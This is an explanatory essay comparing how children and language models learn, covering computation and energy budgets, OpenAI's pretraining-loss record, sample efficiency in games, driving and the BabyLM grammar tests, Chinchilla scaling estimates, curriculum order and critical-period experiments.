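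Even an exact count of the brain's operations would be hard to compare with a training run's, because the same number of operations can produce very different models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by training small models with different combinations of network recipes and text collections from between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The experiments were tiny by commercial standards, so the exact factors may not carry over to large models.

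Some developers report bigger savings at larger scale. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Magic's training run used around half as much computation as GPT-3's, and well under a fifth of the central lifetime figure for a person. Since the resulting model was far better than GPT-3, nobody can infer a model's stage of development from its FLOP total, whatever the right figure for a person is.

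### Who sets the budget

A person has little control over how much computation her brain performs. The skull limits its size, the body can supply it with only about 20 watts, and it works at its own speed throughout her life. Food, sleep and illness make a difference, but parents cannot double the capacity of their child's brain the way a developer can double the number of chips used for training. The computation used in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, doubling about every five and a half months, while the human brain has not changed appreciably in recorded history.

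Energy use shows the difference clearly. A brain drawing 20 watts for 30 years uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours. For a model, assume that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1,400 watts, including cooling and its share of other equipment. These are round numbers for recent hardware. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then need:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip
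- 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds × 1,400 watts = 3.5 × 10¹⁴ joules, or about 97 million kilowatt-hours

The training run uses about 18,000 times as much energy as the brain. This ratio is more certain than the lifetime total of operations because it does not depend on how many operations the brain performs. The brain's energy efficiency per operation does depend on that number. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain performs about 175 times as many operations per joule as the chip. At 10¹³, the low end of Carlsmith's range, it performs less than twice as many. The energy a person uses also produces only one adult, whereas a developer can train a model once and run many copies of it.

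### Childhood and the length of a training run

By the lifetime calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP performs as much computation in a few months as a brain does in a hundred 30-year lives. To finish in a hundred days, the chips together must perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, more than ten thousand times the central estimate for a brain. A developer can reach that rate by dividing the work among many thousands of chips and combining the results, but nobody can divide a childhood among several children in this way.

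Epoch AI examined 38 large language models released after 2020 and found that the time spent on the biggest training runs had grown by about 40 percent a year. It expects this growth to end around 2027, when runs last roughly nine months, because developers would then do better to delay a run than to make it longer.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with a fixed deadline. A company that starts early gets more months of training, but it commits itself to today's chips and methods. Epoch estimates that methods improve by a factor of 3 a year and the computing power a dollar buys by 1.35, so a company that waits a year gets about 4 times as much from each month of training. For a run of L years that ends on the deadline, the effective amount of training is proportional to:

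L × 4.05⁻ᴸ

This reaches its maximum when L is 1 ÷ ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years, which agrees with Epoch's median of 8.6 months (uncertainty range 6 to 14 months). If research speeds up, the best length gets shorter, because a company loses more by committing early.

Unlike a training run, human childhood follows an inherited schedule that a child's surroundings can shift only somewhat. Children everywhere learn to walk, lose their milk teeth and go through puberty at broadly similar ages. A girl born next year will not grow up faster because teaching methods have improved, and her parents would gain nothing by delaying her first day of school until better textbooks arrive. Human development also brings decades of experience, whether or not anyone has planned how to use it.

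### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Progress between models has no schedule of this kind. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements that leading companies normally keep private, and these give unusually direct evidence of how much the pace of progress can change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a predictor on a lot of data. Pachocki therefore wants developers to track how well their models predict.

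The record covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the ordinary pretraining loss averaged over the tokens of the test text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). OpenAI's post gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent for the correct next token. The differences look small because the losses are averaged over a great many easy tokens, but a model has to understand a program quite well to predict the hard ones.

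Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability assigned to the correct token had been rising by about 2 percent a year and then began rising by about 17 percent a year. Children have growth spurts too, but puberty causes those, whereas the fall in a model's loss can speed up because its developers have solved a research problem.

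The cause of the break is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it trained around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, much of the acceleration is delayed progress arriving together. This is consistent with the loss figures. If the model with a loss of 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, loss has fallen by an average of only about 0.04 a year since GPT-4, roughly twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

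The measurement is also in doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could more easily distort the earlier part of the record than the break in 2026. The test text is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

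A larger limitation is that pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. In Mowshowitz's reading, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found a similar pattern outside OpenAI, where open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved over time, at about half the speed of the best open-weight models overall.

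Anyone judging OpenAI's progress by its loss curve would therefore have thought its models nearly stopped developing in 2024 and 2025. But in those years developers taught models to reason at length, and Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models. The more recent break in the loss does not appear in two broader capability indexes. In a research note of 5 December 2026, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer.

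Pachocki thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. If the fall in loss since February comes mostly from a backlog of delayed improvements, it should slow once OpenAI has used them up. If AI systems are now speeding up the research itself, the fast rate could continue. The losses of the next few models should help distinguish between these explanations.

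## How much experience a person and a model need

How much experience a learner needs is separate from how much computation it does, and people appear to need far less experience than models. Researchers call a learner more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given level of skill. If Ana can play a song after ten attempts and Ben needs a hundred, Ana is ten times as sample-efficient. But if Ana has played the piano for years and Ben has never touched one, the number of attempts doesn't show which of them is better at learning.

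### What the learner already knows

In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues tested how much people depend on earlier knowledge when they learn a video game. The game had platforms, ladders and objects that most players recognise at once. The researchers made versions without these cues. In some, they replaced the objects with plain blocks or used background textures to hide which surfaces a player could use. In others, they made things with the same function look different, or turned the whole picture on its side so that gravity pulled sideways.

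People finished the original game in under two minutes. When the researchers hid the main cues about objects all at once, players took more than twenty minutes, moved almost at random and often resorted to memorising what worked. The researchers also ran a learning program on a smaller, related game. It did about as well without most of these cues, because it had never relied on them. Players bring years of experience with objects, gravity and danger, so the two minutes don't measure how fast people learn a game from nothing.

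Programs can also learn some games quickly. Atari 100k, a standard test, allows a program about two hours of play in each of 26 Atari games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human reference score within that time by both the mean and the median. An earlier program, DQN, used 500 times as much play to get comparable results. EfficientZero learns to predict the result of each move and plans with those predictions, using extra computation to make up for limited experience. Its successor reached a median of 1.29 times the human score, which *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes as super-human.

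However, the successor's results vary widely. It beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games, mostly fast ones with frequent rewards. In Private Eye, a detective game in which rewards are rare, it scores 100 points, while a person scores about 70,000. A person's guesses about where to go and what to pick up save a lot of time in such games.

Language models depend on prior knowledge in the same way. A trained model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing one example, which an untrained network cannot do. Anyone reporting sample efficiency therefore has to state the skill, the level reached and what the learner knew at the start.

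### Counting words and tokens

Most comparisons of people and language models begin with the amount of language each one gets. In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, that comes to about 210 million words, or 280 million tokens, over 18 years. Patel gives a rounder figure of about 200 million tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. 20 trillion is 100,000 times Patel's figure, and 200 trillion is a million times.

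Other estimates are similar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses a figure of 100 million words by age 13, with a range of 50 to 200 million. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) put a young child's total at 10 to 100 million words and a typical large model's at 1 to 10 trillion.

The 100,000-fold to million-fold difference between these totals does not measure how much better people are at learning, because the totals are what each learner received, not what each needed to reach the same level. No 18-year-old has a frontier model's working knowledge of law, medicine and dozens of languages, but the model still lacks some abilities that all 18-year-olds have. It also probably did not need all of its text to learn any particular skill.

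Patel's examples of single skills are more informative, because they concern models that have already finished pretraining. To make a model good at a kind of office work, developers pay hundreds of specialists to write sample answers and grading guides. Someone who can already program needs far fewer teachers to learn another programming language. In reinforcement learning, the model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at one task, while a student would do a textbook problem once or twice.

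Part of this expense may arise because a product sold to millions of people has to be more reliable than a person who has just learned a language. But if models could learn office work from a manual and a few corrections, developers would have little reason to pay for so much expert help. Developers can afford to train models inefficiently because, as Patel points out, they spread the cost over billions of sessions.

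### What evolution supplies

The genome is too small for a newborn to have inherited anything like a trained model's weights. The common objection to the word count, that evolution has already done a child's pretraining, therefore cannot be literally true. The genome contains about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and takes two bits to record, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. Only 1 to 2 percent of it codes for proteins. Even GPT-3's weights take up nearly a thousand times as much space as the whole genome, and Patel puts the weights of current frontier models in the terabytes.

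A small amount of inherited information could still make learning easier, as Kotar and Tuckute's experiment with inherited wiring suggests. Patel suggests that evolution found good settings for the brain's learning process and good loss functions, which are the measures of error or success that guide learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone told him that the loss functions were probably more important. In a child, they might include pain, hunger, curiosity and a wish for other people's attention. These signals could take up little room in the genome and still affect what the child learns throughout the day.

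Evolution is probably part of the explanation, but nobody can convert its contribution into tokens and add it to the child's total. Selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce human drives, and developers who wanted to copy that contribution would have to find a substitute by design or by computer search.

### What the senses supply

A child who hears the word "dog" usually also sees, hears or touches one. A model trained only on text learns what dogs are from other words. Counting words therefore leaves out most of a child's experience, but there is no agreed way to count the rest.

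Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would leave frontier models with about a thousand times more. Measuring in bits gives a very different result. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea-pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The two eyes see much the same scene, so suppose that together they send 12 million. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds by the age of 12, which gives:

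- vision: 12 million × 200 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits
- a large text collection: 40 trillion tokens × about 4 bits of information each = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

By this count, the child has received 15 times more data than the model. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, since a kitchen looks almost the same from one second to the next, so the useful part must be far smaller.

People can do without most of this information. Patel notes that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes extends the point to people who are both deaf and blind. He roughly estimates that sight and hearing make up more than 99.5 percent of the data that reaches the brain, so if the volume of data made people quick learners, deafblind people would learn far more slowly about everything. They still have touch, movement and contact with other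 people, which may be enough to give words their meaning.

Patel also argues that deaf people who sign take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no figure, and the claim seems doubtful for children whose parents sign, since they may get about as much language as hearing children. The argument from blindness doesn't depend on this claim.

### Twenty hours of driving

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while companies have collected data from self-driving cars for years. The teenager has also spent 16 years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. Patel says that even if all 16 years count as training, Waymo and Tesla have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much experience.

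That is roughly right for Tesla but probably too high for Waymo, if we count only real driving. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven about 200 million miles without a human driver, and Tesla's customers had driven about 10 billion with its supervised system. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 70 times the teenager's waking hours for Waymo and 3,600 times for Tesla. The companies may not train on every mile, and Waymo also uses billions of simulated miles. Waymo's cars, which have to be safe with nobody at the wheel, must also meet a higher standard than a teenage beginner with 20 hours of practice.

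Another partial explanation is that the software that steers the car has to fit on a computer inside it. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. A brain has thousands of times as many synapses. A small network may need much more data to reach the same level.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare the teenager's 20 or 30 hours with all of Waymo's data, but thinks a fair comparison would still favour people. Developers could in principle give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. He argues that if any known program could learn to drive that way, someone would have done it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Patel observes a similar gap in robotics: a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot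 arm remotely within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not been enough for AI systems to do complex, open-ended work with one.

### Whether a larger model would need less text

People may need less experience than models because their brains are larger. Larger models do need less text to reach the same loss. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and that current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion weights. If one synapse counts as one weight, these models would have to be 20 times larger to match a brain.

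A scaling law gives an estimate of how much this would help. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the final losses of a few hundred training runs. Researchers usually call it the Chinchilla formula, after a model from the same work:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The size term, A/Nᵃ, is the extra loss from too few weights, and the text term, B/Dᵇ, is the extra loss from too little text. The original fit gave a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

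The computation in a training run is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed amount of computation, the loss is lowest when a times the size term equals b times the text term. At that point, a small shift of the budget from text to size, or from size to text, makes no difference, and the model is "compute-optimal". Suppose that its text term is 0.100:

1. The size term is then (0.28 ÷ 0.34) × 0.100, or about 0.082. Together the two terms add 0.182 to the loss.
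2. With unlimited weights the size term disappears, so the text term can rise to 0.182 without making the total loss any worse.
3. The text term has grown 1.82 times. Because it changes only slowly with the amount of text, this allows the model to use 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less text.

For a model with unlimited weights, the general formula for the saving is (1 + b/a)^(1/b). Patel rounds the result to about 10 times. For a model with 20 times as many weights, the same formula gives a saving of about 4.5 times.

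The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding in the published constants biased the predictions. With their corrected constants, a model with unlimited weights would need about 7 times less text. A separate fit by Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, gives a factor of 7.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the original advice on how to divide computation between model size and text. A factor of 7 or 8.5 is tiny next to a ratio of 100,000, so on this formula a larger brain explains very little of the difference.

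The result depends on where the calculation starts. Developers often train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because small models are cheaper to run. If the size term were twice the text term, unlimited weights would reduce the text needed by a factor of about 50 with the original constants and about 20 with the corrected ones. Both factors are far below 100,000, but they show that the ceiling is not always 10.

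The calculation also applies the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it. A compute-optimal model has about one weight for every 20 tokens, while by Patel's figures an adult brain has 500,000 synapses for every token of language. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with one in which model size and the amount of text affect each other. In one test on training runs far outside the fitted range, the Chinchilla formula's error was about six times that of the other formula. The Chinchilla formula also assumes that a model reads its text only once, as *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) notes, whereas people can go back over what they have heard.

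It is also unclear how the loss relates to human learning. One reader of Patel's essay objected that the loss is an unfair way to compare people with language models, because people would be much worse at predicting the next token. Another suggested that a modest fall in loss might suddenly make a model learn new tasks faster. Neither point shows that size explains the gap, but the formula is not enough to rule that explanation out.

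### Training on a childhood's worth of text

Until recently, developers had little reason to limit how much text they used, because new text was easy to get and training on it was usually a better use of computation than repeating old text. That is changing because the supply of web text grows by only about 3 percent a year, far more slowly than the computation used for pretraining. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises the earlier finding that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but the benefit of further passes drops quickly.

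Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how well a model can perform with limited text and unlimited computation. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a childhood. With ordinary methods, models that were too large or were trained on the text too many times began to memorise it, and their predictions on new text got worse. The researchers prevented this by using up to about 30 times the normal strength of weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions.

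Kim and colleagues' best group of five models performed as well as an ordinary model trained on 3.75 times as much text. They estimated by extrapolation that this figure could reach 5.17 with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, but only 2.29 with a single model of unlimited size. In a separate test, eight models further trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat one further trained on 73 billion in the standard way. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in text, though part of it came from better training settings.

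The company Q Labs runs a public challenge with an even smaller limit of 100 million tokens. In March 2026, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that a group of models with 18 billion weights in total had matched a standard model that had read a billion tokens, ten times as many. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) then raised that ratio to 12.9, measured by loss, and to 16 on three simple benchmarks. They saved many versions of a model during training, had each new version learn partly from the predictions of the one before, and combined the versions that best corrected one another's mistakes. The runs made 960 passes over the text in total.

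These savings are large, but the models are still weak. The best system in *q0* answered 49 percent of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science problems from school tests. It was trained on 100 million tokens, about as much language as a ten-year-old has heard and read, if a child encounters 100 million words by 13. A ten-year-old would probably do better, with the help of much experience besides words.

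It is also uncertain whether savings of this size would carry over to commercial models. Kim and colleagues expect theirs to persist with more text, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a saving of about 30 percent from a design change in models trained on a trillion tokens. It also notes that researchers had reported savings of 29 to 50 percent from new training algorithms, but others found savings of at most 9 percent when they compared the algorithms with well-tuned versions of the standard method.

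Byrnes doubts that repeated passes over the same data reveal much about people, because someone replaying a memory usually isn't paying attention to anything else, so the replay takes the place of new experience. On this view, the hundreds of passes are useful for engineering but don't make a model's learning more like a child's.

### Grammar from 10 to 100 million words

The BabyLM challenge, in which researchers train models on roughly as much language as a child encounters, has run every year since 2023. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants choose a limit of 10 million or 100 million words. They may use their own text or the organisers' collection, whose larger version includes 28 million words from recorded conversations with children. Most of the rest comes from children's stories, film subtitles and simple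 encyclopedia articles. Since 2025, the rules have generally limited official entries to ten passes over their text. The organisers introduced this limit partly because children don't encounter every sentence hundreds of times, and partly because entrants with more computing power had an advantage.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) collects the scores of BabyLM entries and similar models. The table adds the score that *Reading Without a Reader* gives for Pythia-410m, a small model with conventional pretraining.

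| Learner | Amount of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, a BabyLM winner | 10 million words | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million words | 86% |
| GPT-2 design | 100 million words | 75% |
| Pythia-410m | about 230 billion words | 80.5% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |

GPT-BERT matched Pythia with about 23,000 times less text. The comparison favors GPT-BERT, which trained partly by filling gaps using the words on both sides. A third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model, so it benefited indirectly from that model's much larger supply of text. Even so, a model can learn most of ordinary English grammar without trillions of tokens. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children have adult-like grammar by age five, after about 50 million words. The best models trained on a similar amount come fairly close to people on BLiMP.

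Language models do much worse on rarer constructions. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to learn some rules of grammar from speech alone, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. On a test of the kinds of sentence discussed in this debate, a GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65 percent. On questions such as "Is the dog that can bark hungry?", GPT-2 models did barely better than guessing, regardless of which text they were trained on or how much, up to 100 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results don't refute Chomsky's argument, contrary to what some researchers have claimed, but don't prove it either.

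Making the training more childlike has not helped much. Models that read 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on BLiMP as models that read that much Wikipedia. In earlier years, no entry that trained on images beat the organisers' baselines, and no entry that learned by interacting with another model beat the best text-only entries. Ordering the text from simple to difficult has not produced consistent gains either. These features of childhood may matter less than they seem to, or current models may be unable to use them.

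Grammar also seems to be one of the easier things to learn from little text. Feng and colleagues trained models on transcripts of home recordings from 20 English-speaking families. On a grammar test like BLiMP, GPT-2 models trained on one family's transcripts averaged 55 percent, and those trained on all 20 families' transcripts averaged 67 percent. Even the models trained on all 20 did no better than guessing on basic knowledge of the world. The recordings contain only a small part of what the children heard, but the same pattern appears with more text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries in the 2026 contest for models trained on 10 million words. These entries scored 67 to 73 percent on BLiMP, but only 36 to 41 percent on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing gives 37.5 percent.

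### Three explanations for the rest

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models, so larger versions of those models cannot close the gap. His best evidence is how much practice models need to learn one more skill after pretraining, which neither evolution nor a lack of general knowledge easily explains. The Chinchilla calculation gives him some support, but it extrapolates too far to settle the question.

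Byrnes thinks the brain uses a learning method that nobody has discovered. He expects that a program using it could be trained to human-level ability, and run, on roughly one consumer graphics card. He bases that estimate mainly on how much computation he thinks the brain does, rather than on sample efficiency. The data comparison supports the narrower claim that people can do something no existing program can, even when the program has the same experience to learn from.

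Others reply that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, either between experienced people and untrained networks or between a whole brain and a small computer in a car. On this view, known methods could close much of the remaining gap, including repeated passes over the same data, synthetic text and planning of the kind EfficientZero uses. Results on Atari and BLiMP show that this is possible for some skills. Most of these methods reduce the experience needed by using more computation, so the gap gives little reason to expect that a human-level system could train on a single graphics card.

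This third view fits the narrow tests best, but nobody has combined these methods in a system that learns as broadly as a child. Its defenders accept that some ideas are missing, particularly for learning a general model of the world that a program can plan with. They expect those ideas to resemble current methods, while Byrnes expects something quite different. His driving example would be a good test. If a program explored virtual worlds, watched videos and read for the equivalent of 18 years, and then learned to drive in 30 hours, developers would know which ideas had been missing and how much computation they require.

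## Learning in stages and training on the whole written record

A child's experience comes in a mostly fixed order. She hears speech for years before she can read, and at school she learns to add whole numbers before fractions. A language model gets most of its text in random order, so a page on heart surgery may come between a recipe and some computer code. This difference affects how the two learn and what we can conclude from their exam results.

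### Every subject at once

Full-corpus training means training one model on most of the text its developers can get, with all fields covered in parallel and the text mostly shuffled. *BabyBabelLM* (Jumelet, Fourtassi and colleagues, 2025) puts current training collections at more than 10 trillion words, which would take about 76,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A person learns English from 100 million words or fewer, which would take at most about nine months to read at the same pace.

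Developers shuffle the text because every update changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects. A model trained on all the law texts before any of the medical ones would lose much of what it had learned about law. Shuffling mixes subjects in each batch, so no large subject goes without practice for long. It also means that the model sees introductory and advanced material together from the start, including counting and calculus.

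The name "full-corpus" is a slight exaggeration. Developers order the material in some late phases of training. Meta, for example, trained its Llama 3 models on shorter passages before longer ones and gave extra weight to high-quality text at the end. The text also leaves out much of what people know, because nobody wrote it down. It may not include how bread dough feels when it is ready, or why a company stopped using a certain supplier. An apprentice learns such things by watching an expert and making mistakes in front of her.

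### Stages without a syllabus

Models learn some things before others even when their training text is shuffled. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2022) tracked how several models learned roughly 600 words from a checklist that researchers use with young children. Early in training, the models mostly predicted words according to how common they are. Later, their predictions began to depend on the preceding word, and then on more of the context. Word frequency predicted the order of learning much better in models than in children. Toddlers say "ball" and "dog" long before "the", the most common word in English, probably because they can see and touch balls and dogs.

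The match is somewhat closer for grammar. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) compared 48 GPT-2 models with 54 children. The models acquired linguistic skills in a consistent order, as children do, and shared some of the children's stages. But from the first steps of training, the models were also improving at the skills they acquired last. A stage in a model may therefore only be the point at which a gradually rising score passes a chosen threshold.

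A shared order of learning is weak evidence that children and models learn in the same way, because almost any learner will pick up simple, common patterns first. The brain-like features that emerge during a model's training are also weak evidence of this. The pace of learning may be more informative than the order.

### Word learning speeds up in children

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) compares how vocabulary grows with experience in children and in models. The data on children came from checklists on which parents mark the words their child says. The checklists cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months, in three American datasets, one Norwegian and one Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists from different ages.

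Frank describes word learning as filling buckets. Each word has its own bucket, and a drop falls into it whenever the child hears the word. When the bucket is full, the child knows the word. Harder words have bigger buckets. In the simplest version, all drops are the same size, so hearing a word at 30 months helps as much as hearing it at 12 months. Frank's version allows the drops to grow as the child gets older. In simplified form:

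odds that a child says a word = constant × ageᵏ

The constant depends on the child and the word. The exponent k measures acceleration, and a value of 1 corresponds to drops of constant size. If a child has a 50 percent chance of saying a word at 18 months, the chance at 24 months would be 57 percent with an exponent of 1 and 97 percent with an exponent of 12.

The average exponents in the five datasets ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and Frank estimates that 99.5 percent of children have an exponent above 1. The version without acceleration fitted badly because it spread the learning of the checklist words from 5 months to 21 years of age, although the children in the data were all three or younger. Children also seem to need fewer examples as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the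 next day.

For the comparison, Frank trained 180 small GPT-2 models on transcripts of conversations with young children. Each model's training text had between 0.5 million and 24 million words, the latter being roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The exponents for individual words clustered around 1. Doubling the text removed about a fifth of the error that more text could still remove, whether the starting amount was one million words or ten million.

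Several changes in children could produce the acceleration. Their memory improves and they process speech faster. In *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood*, Frank and Zettersten (2026) report that word recognition improves steadily from infancy to age five and is closely linked to vocabulary. Children also learn how to learn. A child who knows "cup" and hears "pass me the cup and the whisk" can work out which object is the whisk. Changes in what parents say are a less likely cause, because the number of words per hour stays about the same and parents don't usually match their language closely to the child's level.

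Frank points out that because parents report what a child says, the checklists also reflect improvements in the ability to speak. Frank also notes that the bucket model describes the data well but does not show what causes the acceleration.

The exponent measures how steeply a child's chance of saying a word rises with age, and it could be high even if the drops don't grow. Suppose that all drops are equal, that they arrive at random and that a word needs about 50 of them. A child would then almost never know the word at half the typical age and almost always know it at twice that age, so the exponent would be about 11 without any acceleration. The models' exponents come from gradual changes in a predicted probability, whereas a parent either ticks a word or doesn't, so some of the difference between models and children may come from the measure. The falling number of examples is better evidence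 that children speed up, though later words could also differ in how hard they are to learn.

Models can also become faster learners. A large trained model can use a new word correctly after one example in its context window, but this ability normally appears only after training on far more text than a child gets. In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models*, Wilkins (2026) quotes Frank calling GPT-2 "a nonsense generator" after 30 million words. Frank's experiment is about the first tens of millions of words, when a child has begun to learn quickly but a standard model has not.

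### Models that follow one child's days

A model can show a childlike vocabulary curve if its developers change the training enough. For *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) recorded families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day over most of a child's first thousand days. They trained a separate model for each of eight children on the speech around that child, in the order it occurred. Each model had to discover the sounds of English on its own and then learn which sequences recur.

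On average, the models reached successive vocabulary milestones within 22 days of the children. They also learned nouns in a similar order, although the match was weaker for models with less training. After each simulated day, the researchers repeated speech from that day and earlier ones, favouring recent speech. This repetition was essential, as one child's model learned few words from a single pass and needed about 25 to 30 rounds a day. When trained on only half of each day's recordings, the same model learned about a fifth as many words.

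The close timing is less impressive because Raviv and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, the amount of repetition and the frequency of updates separately for each child. Some of the curve's shape also comes from their decisions to make the part of the model that learns sequences start slowly and speed up later, and to count a word as learned after 15 correct predictions. The models heard a clear computer voice reading the transcripts, without household noise. Still, the study shows that a model can learn thousands of words from one household's speech without prior knowledge of language. It leaves open whether the chronological order helped.

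### Putting easy material first

Some entrants in the BabyLM competition tested whether the order of training data matters. They put short sentences before long ones, or speech to children before encyclopedia articles, and saw no consistent gains.

Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025), in *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, suspected that the problem was people's idea of what is difficult. They first trained a model on 10 million words in random order, then measured how similar each document's update to the model was to the average update for the whole collection. More typical documents scored higher. They used these scores to order the documents for training new models.

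The best of these orders beat random order by more than 10 percentage points for the RoBERTa network design and by more than 4 for Llama, so order can matter a good deal, at least when text is scarce. But starting with the high-scoring documents was not consistently better or worse than starting with the low-scoring ones. If the gains came from learning easy things first, as in a school, the reverse order should have done clearly worse.

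Training RoBERTa first on speech addressed to children and working up to adult books, an order based on human judgement, raised its score by almost 12 points on one dataset. But overall, orders that moved from one kind of material to the next did worse than orders that covered the whole collection in every pass. A model may need continued practice with the earlier material, whereas a pupil keeps her reading skill when she moves on from simple reading books to study history.

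### Whether models have a critical period

For people, the timing of experience matters as well as the order. People who start a second language as adults rarely sound like native speakers, and their grammar is usually weaker than that of people who started in early childhood. Age also affects whether people forget their first language. Adults who emigrate seldom forget theirs, but Korean children adopted by French families later showed no sign of recognising Korean, even though some had lived in Korea for up to eight years.

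Researchers call the years in which a language is easiest to learn the critical period, and they disagree about why it ends. It may end because the brain matures on an inherited schedule, or because learning one language makes the brain less flexible. Language models are useful for testing the second explanation, because they learn languages but do not mature.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained models on 600 million tokens of English and the same amount of German or Finnish. Some models got both languages from the start, and others started English after finishing the first language. The late starters ended up at least as good at English, which is the opposite of the human pattern. They also forgot most of their first language, even after 48 passes through the text in it.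 Models that kept getting text in the first language retained it.

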